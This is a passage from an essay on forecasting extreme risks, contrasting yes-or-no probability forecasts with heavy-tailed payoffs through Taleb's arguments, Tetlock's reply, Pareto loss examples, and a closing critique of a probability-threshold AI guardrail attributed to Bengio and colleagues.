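Human forecasters face the same question. Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about extreme risks, argues that forecasts of yes-or-no events are a poor guide to real gains and losses. His *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) describes a trader who predicts that the market will rise but bets that it will fall. This can be sensible if, for example, the market has a 90% chance of rising 1% and a 10% chance of falling 20%, because the expected change is a loss of 1.1%. A forecaster who gives a 90% chance of a rise every time these odds hold is perfectly calibrated, but would lose money on average by buying.

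Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, says that the difference between the two can be marginal for normal distributions but large for heavy-tailed ones, and that errors in the model affect payoffs more than they affect yes-or-no forecasts. The Pareto distribution used earlier for insurance claims shows why. Suppose a forecaster knows exactly how often losses exceed £1 million. The yes-or-no forecast is equally good whether the probability of exceeding x falls as 1/x² or as 1/x^1.1, but losses above that amount average £2 million in the first case and £11 million in the second.

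Taleb and his co-authors later criticised research on superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, as an attempt to assess extreme risks through sports-like contests. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, reply that the research never had this purpose. They argue that there is no need to choose between improving probability estimates and raising awareness of systemic risk, and that probabilities for yes-or-no questions can provide information about the tail.

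There is a good argument for their side. Anyone who decides how much to spend on preventing a pandemic, and how much on preventing a nuclear war, is making at least a rough judgement of how likely each one is. Refusing to state the probabilities leaves that judgement in place and makes it harder to criticise. Yes-or-no questions can also describe size if there are enough of them. For a loss X that can't be negative,

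$$E[X] = \int_0^\infty P(X>x)\,dx$$

so correct answers to "will the loss exceed x?" at every x would give the expected loss exactly.

The practical disagreement is about the highest thresholds. In the 1/x^1.1 example, with losses starting at £1 million, only 0.6% of losses exceed £100 million, but the part of the curve above that amount contributes 57% of the expected loss. A tournament could test forecasts at the lower thresholds within a few years, but that would leave more than half of the expected loss unchecked. Taleb's objection is therefore convincing where tails are this heavy. With the 1/x² tail, the same part contributes only 0.5%, and ordinary forecasting skill would be much more useful.

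There is limited evidence on whether forecasting skill transfers between subjects. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), a commentary on long-range political forecasts, reports that experts clearly outperformed non-experts on nuclear proliferation but not on changes to national borders. The comparison used ROC curves, which show the share of real events a forecaster catches at each rate of false alarms. These curves depend only on how the forecaster ranks the cases. Dividing every probability by 1,000 would leave them unchanged, so the experts' success doesn't show that their probabilities were the right size.

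The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose has the gap Taleb describes, because it treats harm as a yes-or-no event. Two actions can each have a one-in-a-million chance of harm, even if one could delay a few appointments and the other could shut down every hospital in a city. A developer could set a separate probability limit for each size of harm, but the limit for the largest harms would have to be the lowest, which would make it the hardest to check by counting.
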